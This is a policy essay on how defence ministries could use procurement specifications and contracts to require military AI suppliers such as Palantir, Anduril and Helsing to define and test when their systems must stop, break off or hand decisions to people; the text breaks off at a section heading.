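# Procurement specifications as a way to set safety requirements for military AI suppliers

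## Why a military buyer could decide when AI must stop

Before armed forces buy weapons, software or services, a defence ministry normally writes a procurement specification, which states what the product must do and how the supplier will show that it does it. Governments are the main customers for military AI, so their specifications affect what firms build. Governments could use this influence to make suppliers publish the circumstances in which their systems must stop.

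A drone has orders to destroy a vehicle inside a marked area within twenty minutes, but when the time runs out its software has found no match. It could fly home, circle until someone sends instructions, ditch in an empty field, widen the search, or attack whichever nearby vehicle looks most similar. With a working radio link, the operator can choose, but in Ukraine Russian jamming often breaks the link. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that Ukraine has responded with drones that can carry out part of an attack on their own. Someone decided long before take-off what such a drone would do when its time ran out. An engineer may have picked a default, or the buyer may have set a requirement. The US Department of Defense set one in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*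 (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which requires an American weapon that cannot finish its attack within the intended time and area to break off or get further input from its operator.

A rule of this sort is a stopping condition. It states when an AI system must halt, hand the decision to a person or switch off, or when its owner must withdraw it from service. A stopping-condition standard lists a system's stopping conditions, the required response to each, and the evidence that the response works. One entry for the drone might give the circumstance (no match after twenty minutes), the response (leave the area and land at a set point) and the evidence (a number of test flights over a range full of decoy vehicles).

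### What "stop" means for different products

An observer on a test range can see whether a weapon stops. Under the American directive, an autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In a semi-autonomous one, the operator has already selected the target. A drone sent to attack a tank could be either. If the operator picked out a particular tank, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the operator told it to find any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because the Pentagon does not accept a model of tank as a specific target. Outside the directive, the term is used more loosely. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower terms. A specification that ties its stopping rule to the label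 therefore invites disputes about what the label covers, so it is safer to describe the weapon's behaviour.

A decision-support system proposes targets or plans to people and does not release a weapon. For such a system, stopping means withholding a proposal or passing the case to an analyst with a warning that the data are too thin. The strike may still go ahead on the staff's own judgement, so a halt is less disruptive than it would be in a weapon, but it also prevents less. Directive 3000.09 leaves out systems that are not weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike is a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, some products that firms now sell as planning aids could fall under the rules for weapons.

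Stopping rules are harder to set for general-purpose models, which are large AI models, such as Claude or GPT, built for many uses and often embedded in another firm's product. The model's maker may know nothing about the drone or its twenty-minute rule, so that rule has to sit in the software of the integrator, the firm that combines the components and usually holds the government contract. For the model itself, stopping can mean refusing a request, cutting a connection, or retiring a whole version. Retirement is the most difficult of these because a single version may run in a dozen products, and retiring it would halt them all.

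### When the design can still change

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases. The second and third columns below apply their scheme to the drone.

| Phase | What happens with the drone | Room to change how it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Assessment of operational requirements | The army decides that it must hit vehicles despite jamming | Wide: it may find that it needs no autonomy |
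| 2. Specification of technical requirements | Officials write down what happens after twenty minutes and what counts as proof | Wide, if nobody has built the drone yet |
| 3. Exploration of supplier options and solicitation of tenders | Firms read the terms and offer designs | Considerable: bidders can still adapt |
| 4. Evaluation, negotiation and selection | The ministry compares bids and bargains | Some, at a price |
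| 5. Contract and delivery management | The supplier delivers drones and software updates | Little, unless the contract obliges the supplier to make changes |
| 6. Review | The ministry looks back at the purchase | Mostly for the next version |

The paper singles out specification and contracting as the stages at which to act. At the specification stage, the ministry has to write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable", and any principle it leaves out may be difficult to add later. The contract then sets out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures.

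This sequence suits aircraft better than software. The US Air Force conceived the F-35 fighter in the mid-1990s and received the first ones in 2011, which left plenty of time to argue over a specification. Representatives of Palantir and Anduril, two American defence technology firms, told a British parliamentary committee that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. For AI, the six phases often overlap and repeat. Britain's 2024 procurement model encourages this by having the ministry field a minimum version quickly and improve it in use, with a limit of three years for digital programmes and five for equipment. Each round gives the buyer another chance to add a stopping condition, though an update can also break one that used to work.

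Buying off the shelf causes more trouble, because the product is designed before the buyer writes any requirements. In an earlier essay for SIPRI, Goussac warned that armed forces which buy this way have less control over design and testing, and run a greater risk of fielding something unsafe. Ukraine's Brave1 marketplace leaves hardly any specification phase, because military units choose for themselves from a catalogue of more than 1,000 products. Control over the catalogue remains, however. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review before Brave1 will fund or market them, and reviewers could in principle check for a stopping condition, though few details of the review are public.

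### The case for using procurement this way

Goussac and Boulanin's main argument is about timing. Many of the decisions that determine whether soldiers can use a system responsibly, such as how an operator oversees it and how testers will examine it, are made during procurement, and later users inherit them. Suppliers also need to know what a ministry expects before they design anything. Otherwise they have to guess, and the ministry may pay for a product it cannot lawfully use. Some safeguards already happen alongside the purchase, most importantly the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of states that have joined it.

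The paper sets conditions for the ministry, which has to ask whether it needs the AI at all, keep the means to test a supplier's claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for which decision. The paper also warns that faster buying encourages close cooperation with suppliers, and that industry may end up shaping the military's requirements as a result.

Anke Allenhöfer, lead counsel at a defence technology company and a reserve officer in the German armed forces, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) that the law of war obliges armed forces to distinguish military targets from civilians but prescribes no technical means of doing so. Engineers determine those means when they choose training data, software architecture, tests and operator controls. Reversing those choices later is difficult and expensive. An Article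 36 review can establish whether a state may use the finished weapon, whereas a tender reaches the engineers while they are still making those choices.

Allenhöfer proposes two kinds of criteria for a tender. A product that fails a mandatory criterion is excluded, while meeting a weighted criterion only improves a bid's score. She would make compliance with the law of war mandatory, once officials have broken it down into points they can verify, and would give weight to qualities such as explainability, robustness and auditability. If a ministry treated the drone's reliable break-off after twenty minutes as a weighted criterion worth ten points in a hundred, a cheaper drone without it could still win. Allenhöfer does not discuss that example, but a rule that keeps a drone from attacking the wrong vehicle surely belongs among the mandatory criteria.

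She would also extend the buyer's rights past delivery, since retraining can change how a system behaves. The contract would require the manufacturer to accept repeated legal reviews and make the resulting changes. Careful testing and good training data cost money, which firms will spend only if buyers consistently reward them for it. Her larger hope is that if several large buyers set similar criteria, manufacturers would have reason to build their whole range to the same standard, much as companies outside the European Union often follow its rules everywhere to avoid making two versions.

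Neither text documents a case in which a specification changed how a military AI system behaves, though the two offer a plausible account of where a buyer has leverage. Goussac and Boulanin draw on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and they concede that it is difficult to establish how governments carry their commitments on responsible AI into faster procurement. Allenhöfer works in an industry where some firms would gain from tenders that reward spending on compliance. That interest matters when weighing her argument, but her work also puts her close to the point where designs become hard to change.

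A Pentagon official gave a rival view of where safety should come from, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is hard to fault as a statement about blame, and a stopping condition doesn't shift blame to a machine. But an operator who loses the radio link can no longer intervene, so they can exercise responsibility only beforehand, when deciding whether to launch. To make that decision, they need to know what the drone will do if it finds nothing.

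### Limits from the buyer and limits from the supplier

Either the ministry or the supplier can set a rule for the drone, such as one against attacking people. If the ministry puts the rule in the specification, the supplier has to build it in and prove that it works, and the ministry can relax it later. If the supplier puts the rule in its usage policy, which limits what customers may do with its product, a customer who wants to go further has to ask the supplier. Engineers might implement both with the same code, but the two arrangements differ in who may change the rule and who can enforce it against whom.

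The US government insists on keeping that power for itself. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, requires national security agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can block, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US personnel depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with firms that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, interprets the first requirement as "no 'kill switches'". He connects it with the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of Claude, over two limits that the company refused to drop.

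Trump's memorandum also calls for controllable AI, which it defines as AI whose operation and outcomes can be monitored and whose users can "take corrective action as needed". A drone that breaks off after twenty minutes because the army specified that limit meets both this requirement and the one for knowledge and approval, but a drone that breaks off because its manufacturer sent a command without telling the army violates the second. The wording on knowledge and approval also seems to allow a third arrangement, in which the supplier designs the stop and the government accepts it when it signs the contract.

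The supplier would probably write the first draft of a stopping-condition standard, because it usually knows best where its software fails. Once the ministry accepts the draft into the contract, the conditions are the buyer's limits, even if the supplier wrote them.

One weakness of buyers' limits is that they cover only what the buyer wants to prevent. A ministry that is happy for its drone to pick a substitute target will not require it to break off instead, and a ministry that does require this can later waive it. Nguyen argues that Congress, rather than the laboratory, the executive or the courts, should decide what military AI may lawfully do. Publishing the conditions would let legislators see what the ministry had asked for, but would not settle who should have that authority.

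### Whether any government requires one

A published standard for stopping conditions is a proposal that combines parts that already exist separately. Goussac and Boulanin, writing for SIPRI, recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, down to acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. Allenhöfer offers mandatory criteria, and the Pentagon's rule for a weapon that reaches its time or area limit is a model for the standard's content. Having the supplier publish its own list of stopping conditions goes further than all of these, and neither Allenhöfer nor Goussac and Boulanin ask for it.

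As of December 2026, no government appears to require such a document. The United States comes close in one respect, because Directive 3000.09 is public and contains a stopping rule. But the directive binds the Pentagon's own offices, covers only weapons, and does not require suppliers to publish anything. Its terms may also change, since Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within ninety days. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, but the vote alone does not bind suppliers. Ukraine's digital ministry said in 2024 that it did not intend to propose regulating AI in defence. Any exception is most likely to be in Britain or Japan, whose defence ministries issued guidance for AI projects in November 2024 and June 2025 respectively. Individual contracts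 may also contain stopping conditions that outsiders never see.

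## The firms that supply military AI and what they sell

Any rule about stopping conditions would first affect a small group of companies. Palantir sells software that helps military staff find and choose targets. Anduril sells drones, interceptors and the software that runs them. Helsing, a German firm, makes an attack drone and software for combat aircraft. Their products can stop at different points, and the firms hold different kinds of contract, so each would have to do something different to meet the same requirement.

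Press reports usually give a contract's ceiling, the most a government may order under it. The sum the government has legally committed, which American officials call obligated money, can be far smaller. Palantir's largest agreement with the US Army, from the summer of 2025, has a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, lists $71 million of that as obligated, less than 1 per cent.

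### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Palantir's founders set out to use PayPal's fraud-detection methods to fight terrorism, and the company still specialises in bringing a customer's scattered records together in one place. Its best-known military product grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to apply AI to drone and satellite footage. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took its place.

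In *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explains how the resulting software works. Computer-vision models search live video and put a yellow box around possible targets, and an analyst checks the label. When a user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft or other weapons within reach and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike from the same screen, and watches the result through drone or satellite feeds.

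A buyer could require a check at any of these steps. The software could hide detections below a set confidence level, or refuse to propose weapons until a named analyst has confirmed the label. It could also block a strike order when the latest image of the target is more than ten minutes old or when data on nearby civilians is incomplete. This last check would be the most useful because it interrupts the order itself. Hiding weak detections is risky because an analyst is unlikely to notice that one is missing.

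Such stops would slow the staff, and speed is the main reason for buying Maven. According to CSIS, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what they could have managed before. If a stop added five minutes of an analyst's time per target, 1,000 targets would take about 83 more hours of work. That is about four hours per person for a targeting cell of roughly twenty, the size the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used with Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024. The extra work seems manageable on an average day, although targets do not arrive at an even pace.

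CSIS argues that the software speeds up decisions without any loss of rigour. Its main evidence is that the twenty people matched the output of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. That output is impressive, but CSIS gives no figure for how often the analysts caught a wrong label. Toh and Ayoub worry that operators may become too willing to accept the software's recommendations. If they are right, a stop that only requires the user to confirm would achieve little, and the software would have to withhold the option until the missing information arrived.

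The Pentagon awarded the main Maven contract in May 2024 with a ceiling of $480 million, and raised the ceiling to $1.275 billion a year later. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists Palantir as the only bidder and shows about $293 million obligated by September 2025. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the defence budget. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, though a request is not a commitment to spend. Poland's defence ministry signed a contract on 27 November 2026 for five years' access to the software at about $300 million, as Weeks reports in *Poland Purchases Palantir's Maven Software* (2026).

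Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. The statement does not include any circumstances in which Maven would withhold a target from the person approving a strike, and it is unclear whether Palantir publishes a list of such circumstances elsewhere.

### Anduril and Lattice

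Anduril, founded in 2017, built its business on a software platform called Lattice. One of its first customers was the US border service, which has more than 300 Anduril surveillance towers on the southern border. Lattice combines data from the towers' cameras and sensors, picks out people or vehicles, and alerts an agent. Anduril has since used the same software in weapons, where it helps drones identify and track targets and communicate with each other and their operators.

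DroneXL (2026) describes several of these weapons. The Anvil is an interceptor that destroys small drones by ramming them at close to 200 miles an hour. The Anvil-M adds a fire-control module and a munition. The Barracuda is a family of cruise missiles that aircraft, ships and helicopters can launch.

At its top speed an Anvil covers a kilometre in about eleven seconds, so an operator who sees a mistake has very little time to abort the attack. Any stop after launch would have to be largely automatic. For example, the interceptor might turn away if its target's track merged with that of a crewed aircraft, or if the target left a permitted area. The Anvil-M's fire-control module could also hold back the munition even after the interceptor had reached the target. A Barracuda would usually have longer to receive new instructions, if its link survived.

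Because all these products share the Lattice software, Anduril could write one stop function and use it across much of its product line. A faulty update could also disable that function across the same products, so a buyer would want new evidence that it works on each weapon after each major change.

In March 2026, the US Army combined about 120 existing contracts into Anduril's broadest contract, worth up to $20 billion over ten years. Anduril's president, Matt Steckman, called it "an ordering guide" from which any federal buyer could purchase the company's commercial products (DefenseScoop, 2026). Funding is determined with each order, according to the Pentagon's notice (reproduced in *Anduril Bags $20 Billion U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Contract*, 2026). The first order, worth $87 million, was for Lattice as the command software of a counter-drone task force.

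An older contract has far more money committed to it. US Special Operations Command agreed in January 2022 to buy air defences from Anduril, including Anvils and jammers, and Toh and Ayoub put the contract's obligations at $906 million out of a possible $968 million. The Army's contract for augmented-reality headsets, which Anduril took over from Microsoft, has a ceiling of $22 billion but only $139 million obligated.

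The U.S. Army (2026) presented the March agreement as a way to cut administrative costs and field equipment faster. It is unclear whether Anduril publishes any stopping conditions for Lattice or for a weapon that uses it.

### Helsing's attack drone and aircraft software

Helsing's HX-2 is a 12-kilogram attack drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. The company says on its product page, *HX-2*, that the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a signal or a continuous data connection. It also promises there that a human operator "stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions". A person in the loop has to approve an action before it happens, whereas a person on the loop watches and can call it off. Nobody can call off an action without a signal, so the two claims are consistent only if the operator has made every critical decision before the link fails.

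Helsing's HX-2 drone can detect and classify objects by itself and keeps tracking its target in the final approach even if the data link drops, Calibre Defence reports. Helsing could technically let the AI decide whether to attack, but leaves that decision to people on ethical grounds, in line with what Western armed forces ask for. UAS Vision's *Update on Helsing HX-2 Current Development Status* describes the operator as on the loop and adds that the drone can complete a mission without human input.

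A buyer cannot learn from this what the HX-2 does if it loses its link after launch but before anyone has approved a target, or if it can no longer find the vehicle that the operator approved. A stopping condition could make the drone turn back if it loses the link, and another could make it break off its attack unless what it detects matches the approved vehicle closely enough. Customers may want different settings. According to Janes, Ukraine would not use the HX-2's automatic target recognition, to avoid hitting civilian sites such as kindergartens. A published list of stopping conditions would therefore have to state which customer's version it describes, or at least which settings a customer can change.

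In its ethics statement, *Dedication To Mission*, Helsing concedes that a person's ability to scrutinise AI depends on how tired and busy they are, how reliable they believe the AI to be, and how well the interface works. The company also wants the technology to be "understandable, transparent and auditable", and has guidelines for deciding which countries to sell to. But neither the statement nor the HX-2 page contains stopping conditions.

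Germany's parliament has kept unusually tight control over the purchase of the HX-2. On 25 February 2026 its budget committee approved contracts of about €269 million each for Helsing and a rival, Stark. DroneXL (2026) reported that the committee also removed the planned ceilings of €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. According to SMG Conferences, further options could add up to €1 billion to each deal if the drones are technically mature enough and lawmakers agree. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) adds that the firm orders so far cover only the munitions needed for qualification, the tests a weapon must pass before the army may use it. The HX-2 has passed its live-warhead trials but has not completed qualification. Parliament has thus made the larger purchase depend on evidence of technical maturity,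 and it could also require evidence about stopping.

Helsing develops mission software for combat aircraft, which connects an aircraft's sensors, weapons and other systems. *Helsing lands Germany's €580M combat-cloud contract* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Germany was preparing a €580 million contract for such software, which it wanted to salvage from the failed Franco-German fighter project FCAS. On 4 November Helsing gave the German procurement office the source code of the first version. Großwald's *Helsing Hands BAAINBw the MissionOSBw Source Code* (2026) describes the software as state-owned. Germany could therefore inspect a stop in the code and, if it has engineers who understand the system, change it without waiting for Helsing.

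A week later Helsing launched Clarity, a platform of AI agents that finds targets and assigns them to weapons, as reported in hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026). That takes the company into Palantir's market. If a customer sent targets from Clarity to an HX-2, one supplier would control the software used before and after the decision to attack.

### Developers of general-purpose models

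In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to build prototypes for tasks ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting" (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, which Biddle obtained through a lawsuit. All four agreements provide for the company and the military to share information with each other, so the developers may know more about how the Pentagon uses their models than an ordinary software vendor would. Heavy redactions make it hard to tell how much they know.

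The developer of a language model can train it to refuse some requests or add a filter that checks its answers, and the platform around the model can limit which data and tools it may use. In Maven, Anthropic's Claude handled natural-language questions. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that models of this kind can find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. The Pentagon has since set out to remove Claude from its systems, and has reached agreements with companies including OpenAI and Google to use their AI on classified networks.

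Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identify capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give substantial help with building a biological weapon. They also describe the safeguards that each company intends to have in place if a model acquires those capabilities. In outline, this resembles a stopping-condition standard, with a circumstance, a response and some account of how the company will test for the circumstance. Helsing has published principles, which are less like such a standard and harder to check.

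However, the frameworks mostly govern the developer's decisions about training, securing and releasing models. An officer could read all three and still not know whether a model inside a targeting platform will propose a strike when its data are out of date. The developer may not know either, since the answer depends partly on what information the platform gives the model about the age of the data.

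### Newer drone firms and established arms makers

Shield AI, an American company, makes the V-BAT drone and Hivemind, software that pilots drones without a human operator. Toh and Ayoub list a $72 million Navy contract for V-BAT prototypes, all of it obligated, and a $229 million Coast Guard contract with $22 million obligated. Stark's Virtus competes directly with the HX-2, so the same questions about a lost link and a lost target apply to it. Quantum Systems supplies the German army with Twister reconnaissance drones. Sacra's *Quantum Systems wins Bundeswehr Twister framework* gives a maximum of 747 drones, with 147 on firm order. Because the Twister is unarmed, it cannot attack the wrong vehicle if it fails to stop, though the army may lose its view of the enemy if the drone stops too readily.

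Established arms makers are entering the same market. Germany signed a framework contract with Rheinmetall in April 2026 for the FV-014, another attack drone. Fiorenza's *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall* reports that the company values the contract in billions of euros. The first order is worth €300 million.

The table compares contract ceilings with the amounts committed. The American obligations come from Toh and Ayoub's March report, except for Anduril's first order under the enterprise agreement. Some will have risen since then.

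| Supplier | Product and buyer | Contract date | Ceiling | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Maven, Pentagon | May 2024 | $1.275 billion, after an increase in 2025 | $293 million |
| Palantir | Enterprise agreement, US Army | July 2025 | $10 billion | $71 million |
| Palantir | Maven, Poland | November 2026 | None reported | About $300 million over five years |
| Anduril | Air defences, US Special Operations Command | January 2022 | $968 million | $906 million |
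| Anduril | Headsets, US Army | April 2025 | $22 billion | $139 million |
| Anduril | Enterprise agreement, US Army | March 2026 | $20 billion | Set by each order; the first was $87 million |
| Helsing | HX-2, Germany | February 2026 | About €269 million approved, plus conditional options | Only munitions for qualification |
| OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic | Prototypes, Pentagon | July 2025 | $200 million each | Unclear |
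| Shield AI | V-BAT, US Coast Guard | June 2024 | $229 million | $22 million |
| Rheinmetall | FV-014, Germany | April 2026 | Billions of euros | €300 million first order |

A large gap between the two columns helps a government that wants to add a stopping condition. The government has agreed on how to buy but has not yet placed most of its orders, so it can withhold them while it negotiates. By contrast, little was left to order under Anduril's air-defence contract.

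### How fast Palantir and Anduril have grown

Toh and Ayoub conclude that Palantir and Anduril have increased their share of defence revenue faster than most other contractors. They ranked the 100 firms with the highest US defence revenue in fiscal 2025 by their median annual revenue growth between 2016 and 2025. Anduril came first with 143 per cent, and Palantir fifth with 54 per cent.

These figures show revenue growth, not market share. Ranking firms by relative growth in share should give much the same order, because each firm's share is its revenue divided by the same total in a given year. The measure favours young companies such as Anduril, which did not exist in 2016, because a firm that starts near zero can double its revenue with one modest contract.

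The report's second comparison addresses part of this problem by starting in the first year that each company earned more than $10 million from defence. Palantir's defence revenue grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, or about 34 per cent a year. Anduril's grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, or about 80 per cent a year. Toh and Ayoub compared each company with the 20 contractors closest to it in revenue in its starting year, and both grew far faster than their peers. The comparison still relies on hindsight, because both companies were already known to be successful when they were chosen.

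Palantir and Anduril are still small defence suppliers. Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor, earned $76 billion from defence contracts in fiscal 2025, about 42 times as much as the two combined. Growth of 2 per cent would add $1.5 billion to Lockheed's revenue, more than either newcomer's entire defence revenue. Public figures may miss some of the newcomers' income, because intelligence agencies can keep their AI spending secret, but the missing income would have to be enormous to bring either firm close to Lockheed's size. A stopping requirement that applied only to the new AI firms would leave out the companies that still build most of the weapons.

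There seems to be no equivalent calculation yet for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. Anduril's $20 billion agreement can't be used as a substitute, because that figure is the maximum value of the agreement. Orders are still being placed, including $192 million in September for TITAN, an Army intelligence system, as Smith reported in *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders* (2026). These orders are consistent with further growth, but calculating market share would also require the other contractors' revenue.

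### Why no single firm controls every stop

These suppliers also depend on one another. On TITAN, Palantir leads production, while Anduril integrates the hardware and the shelter that houses it. Shield AI relies on Palantir for key components. In a Pentagon contest for software to direct drone swarms, Applied Intuition, another autonomy company, leads a bid that would use an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into machine-readable instructions.

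Maven had at least three layers when Claude was part of it. Anthropic supplied the language model, under a partnership with Palantir and a separate contract with the Pentagon. Palantir supplied the platform. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) says that Palantir owns Maven and licenses it to the military, even though taxpayers funded its development. Other manufacturers, under their own contracts, supplied the weapons used in the strikes.

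Suppose an image model labels a bus as a missile launcher. The language model repeats the error in its summary, the platform proposes a weapon, and a tired officer approves the strike. Anthropic could have trained Claude to flag the weak evidence, but the false label would have stayed on the screen. Palantir could have blocked the order inside Maven, but the officer could still have given it by telephone. The missile's manufacturer could have made it break off if the target didn't match the picture it had received, but that picture showed the bus, so the target would have matched. The missile could therefore hit the bus even if every supplier met the terms of its own contract.

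hartpunkt's *MOSA* (2026) reports that the German armed forces have begun to use a modular, open architecture in their arms projects. One attraction of such designs is that a buyer can replace a component without replacing the whole system, which reduces dependence on any one supplier. But a replacement can also create safety gaps. For example, a platform might rely on one model to flag uncertain outputs and lose that warning when another model takes over. After each replacement, someone has to check that the remaining parts still send and respond to the same stop signals.

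The integrator is the obvious candidate for that job because it sees how the components fit together, but it may not be able to inspect another company's model, and a separate contract may cover the weapon. The government is usually the only organisation with a contractual relationship at every level, so it would have to specify which component detects each problem, which one must respond, and which supplier is responsible for the connection between them.

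## What a stopping-condition standard would have to say

The termination clause of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 already contains the core of a stopping rule for weapons. It requires a weapon to break off an attack or consult its operator when it cannot finish the attack within the intended time and area, or within any other constraints that the commander and operator intended. The clause applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The White House ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, but there does not appear to be a new text yet. US Senator Gallego (2026) has asked the Pentagon how it would offset the risks of a version that shortened testing.

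The directive also applies the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI to these weapons. One of them, that AI should be "governable", calls for systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and for the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows "unintended behavior". The termination clause deals with limits set in advance, such as an area on a map, while the governable principle also covers behavior that no one anticipated.

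### What the Pentagon's wording leaves open

An engineer could not build a stop from these two rules alone. Suppose an army gives its drone twenty minutes to find a vehicle. The termination clause does not limit how long the drone can take to react when the time runs out. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would travel another three kilometres if it took a minute to react. It is also unclear whether the clause applies while the drone is still searching, because the directive's glossary defines "unintended engagement" but not "engagement". A supplier could argue that an engagement begins only once the drone has found a target.

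The governable principle has a similar gap. Nobody can recognise unintended behaviour without a record of what the buyer and the designers intended. If the specification lets the drone attack whichever vehicle looks most similar, a drone that hits a farmer's lorry may have behaved exactly as designed, even though no commander wanted the lorry hit. The principle also doesn't specify whether the software or a person should disengage the system.

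As for proof, the directive calls for tests that give "sufficient confidence" and a risk of unintended engagements at "acceptable levels", but it has no figures for either. It assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which suggests that the Pentagon had none in 2023. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that current certification procedures come from conventional weapons and offer little clarity on how to measure AI. A directive that covers everything from guided missiles to drone swarms could hardly set one number for all of them, so the numbers have to come from each product's specification.

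### Four levels of stopping

A stop can end one attack or shut down an entire product line. A standard has to distinguish between these levels because their consequences differ enormously and different people should decide on each.

| Level | What stops | Typical triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | One attack, or one proposed target | Low confidence in the identification; signs of civilians or surrender | The software, or the operator if the link works |
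| Mission | One flight, or one session of targeting work | Time or area exceeded; lost link; conditions that nobody has tested; unapproved software | The software, within limits that the commander set |
| Fleet | Every copy of a product or version | A serious incident; too many missed stops; unapproved software on several units | The defence ministry |
| Company | Development, delivery or sale | The same fault in several products; a failure that the supplier cannot explain | The supplier, under pressure from its customers |

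The termination clause applies to individual engagements. The governable principle could apply to a whole fleet, since it refers to deployed systems in the plural, but neither rule specifies when a company should stop developing or selling a system. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, by contrast, apply mainly at the company level.

A fleet-wide stop can leave an army without a weapon in the middle of a battle, so the ministry has to control it. President Trump's June memorandum also favors ministry control. The supplier would have to report the trigger, perhaps within 24 hours, and recommend a response. At the company level, the supplier pauses its own work until it understands the fault. A defect in a stop function that several products share would be an obvious reason to pause. A ministry can withhold its own orders but cannot easily prevent sales to other customers,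 so this level depends most on what the firm has promised.

### Choosing the triggers

Limits on time and area are the easiest to build, since the drone needs only a clock and a position reading that jamming has not corrupted. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes fail-safe functions that users set before launch. These make a weapon stop, destroy itself or return to a set area if it leaves its limits or malfunctions. Returning takes flight time, however. A drone that can fly for forty minutes and takes ten to reach its search area has no reserve left if it searches for twenty and then flies home. In a headwind, it would come down before reaching home, still carrying its warhead.

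A lost link allows more responses. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a catalogue of risk questions compiled for the US Navy at CNA, a federally funded research centre, lists several, including carrying on with the last instruction, holding course or circling, returning to base, calling for instructions over a possibly insecure channel, and self-destructing. It also includes the question of whether the system can be prevented from attacking any target that an operator had not already selected. Circling makes sense over open sea but not above an enemy air-defence battery. Whichever response the buyer chooses, the entry has to define how long a silence counts as a lost link, because radio links often drop for a second or two.

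Image-recognition software usually gives each identification a confidence score, and a low score is an obvious reason to stop. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe how performance can fall quickly in settings that differ from the training data, even when a person would consider the difference irrelevant. A model trained on images of forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert and still give those identifications high scores. A standard therefore needs a separate trigger for stopping when the drone is outside tested conditions, based on facts the software can check without the recognition model, such as the region, the season, the hour and the state of the camera. If testers never flew the drone over snow, it should not attack over snow without a new decision by a commander.

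Signs of civilians or surrender are the hardest triggers to write. Boulanin and colleagues point out that a person's status can change at any moment, as when a soldier surrenders, so a target profile built on technical characteristics cannot by itself keep a weapon within the law. Stumborg and colleagues ask whether a system can recognise a signal both sides have agreed on, and whether it can recognise surrender by soldiers who never learned to signal to a machine. They found recognition of surrender in only two of the almost 200 documents they analysed. For a weapon that attacks people, an entry that relied on software to detect surrender would have little evidence behind it. It would be safer to forbid any attack on a person while the link to the operator is down.

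An unapproved software change is much simpler to detect. At start-up, the weapon computes a digital fingerprint of its software, checks it against the buyer's list of approved versions, and will not arm without a match. Directive 3000.09 requires tests after changes to confirm that critical safety features still work, but it does not require a weapon to lock itself if someone skips them.

Software that never changes can also become unsafe, for instance if the enemy starts to move troops in civilian lorries. *Governing AI Technologies in Military Systems from the Bottom Up* (Nadibaidze, 2025) gathers proposals from lawyers, soldiers, engineers and other experts, including a limit on how long a military AI system may stay in use before someone reviews or retests it. A standard could set this limit by putting an expiry date on the approval. After that date, the drone would be unable to arm,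 just as it would be with the wrong software.

### What one entry contains

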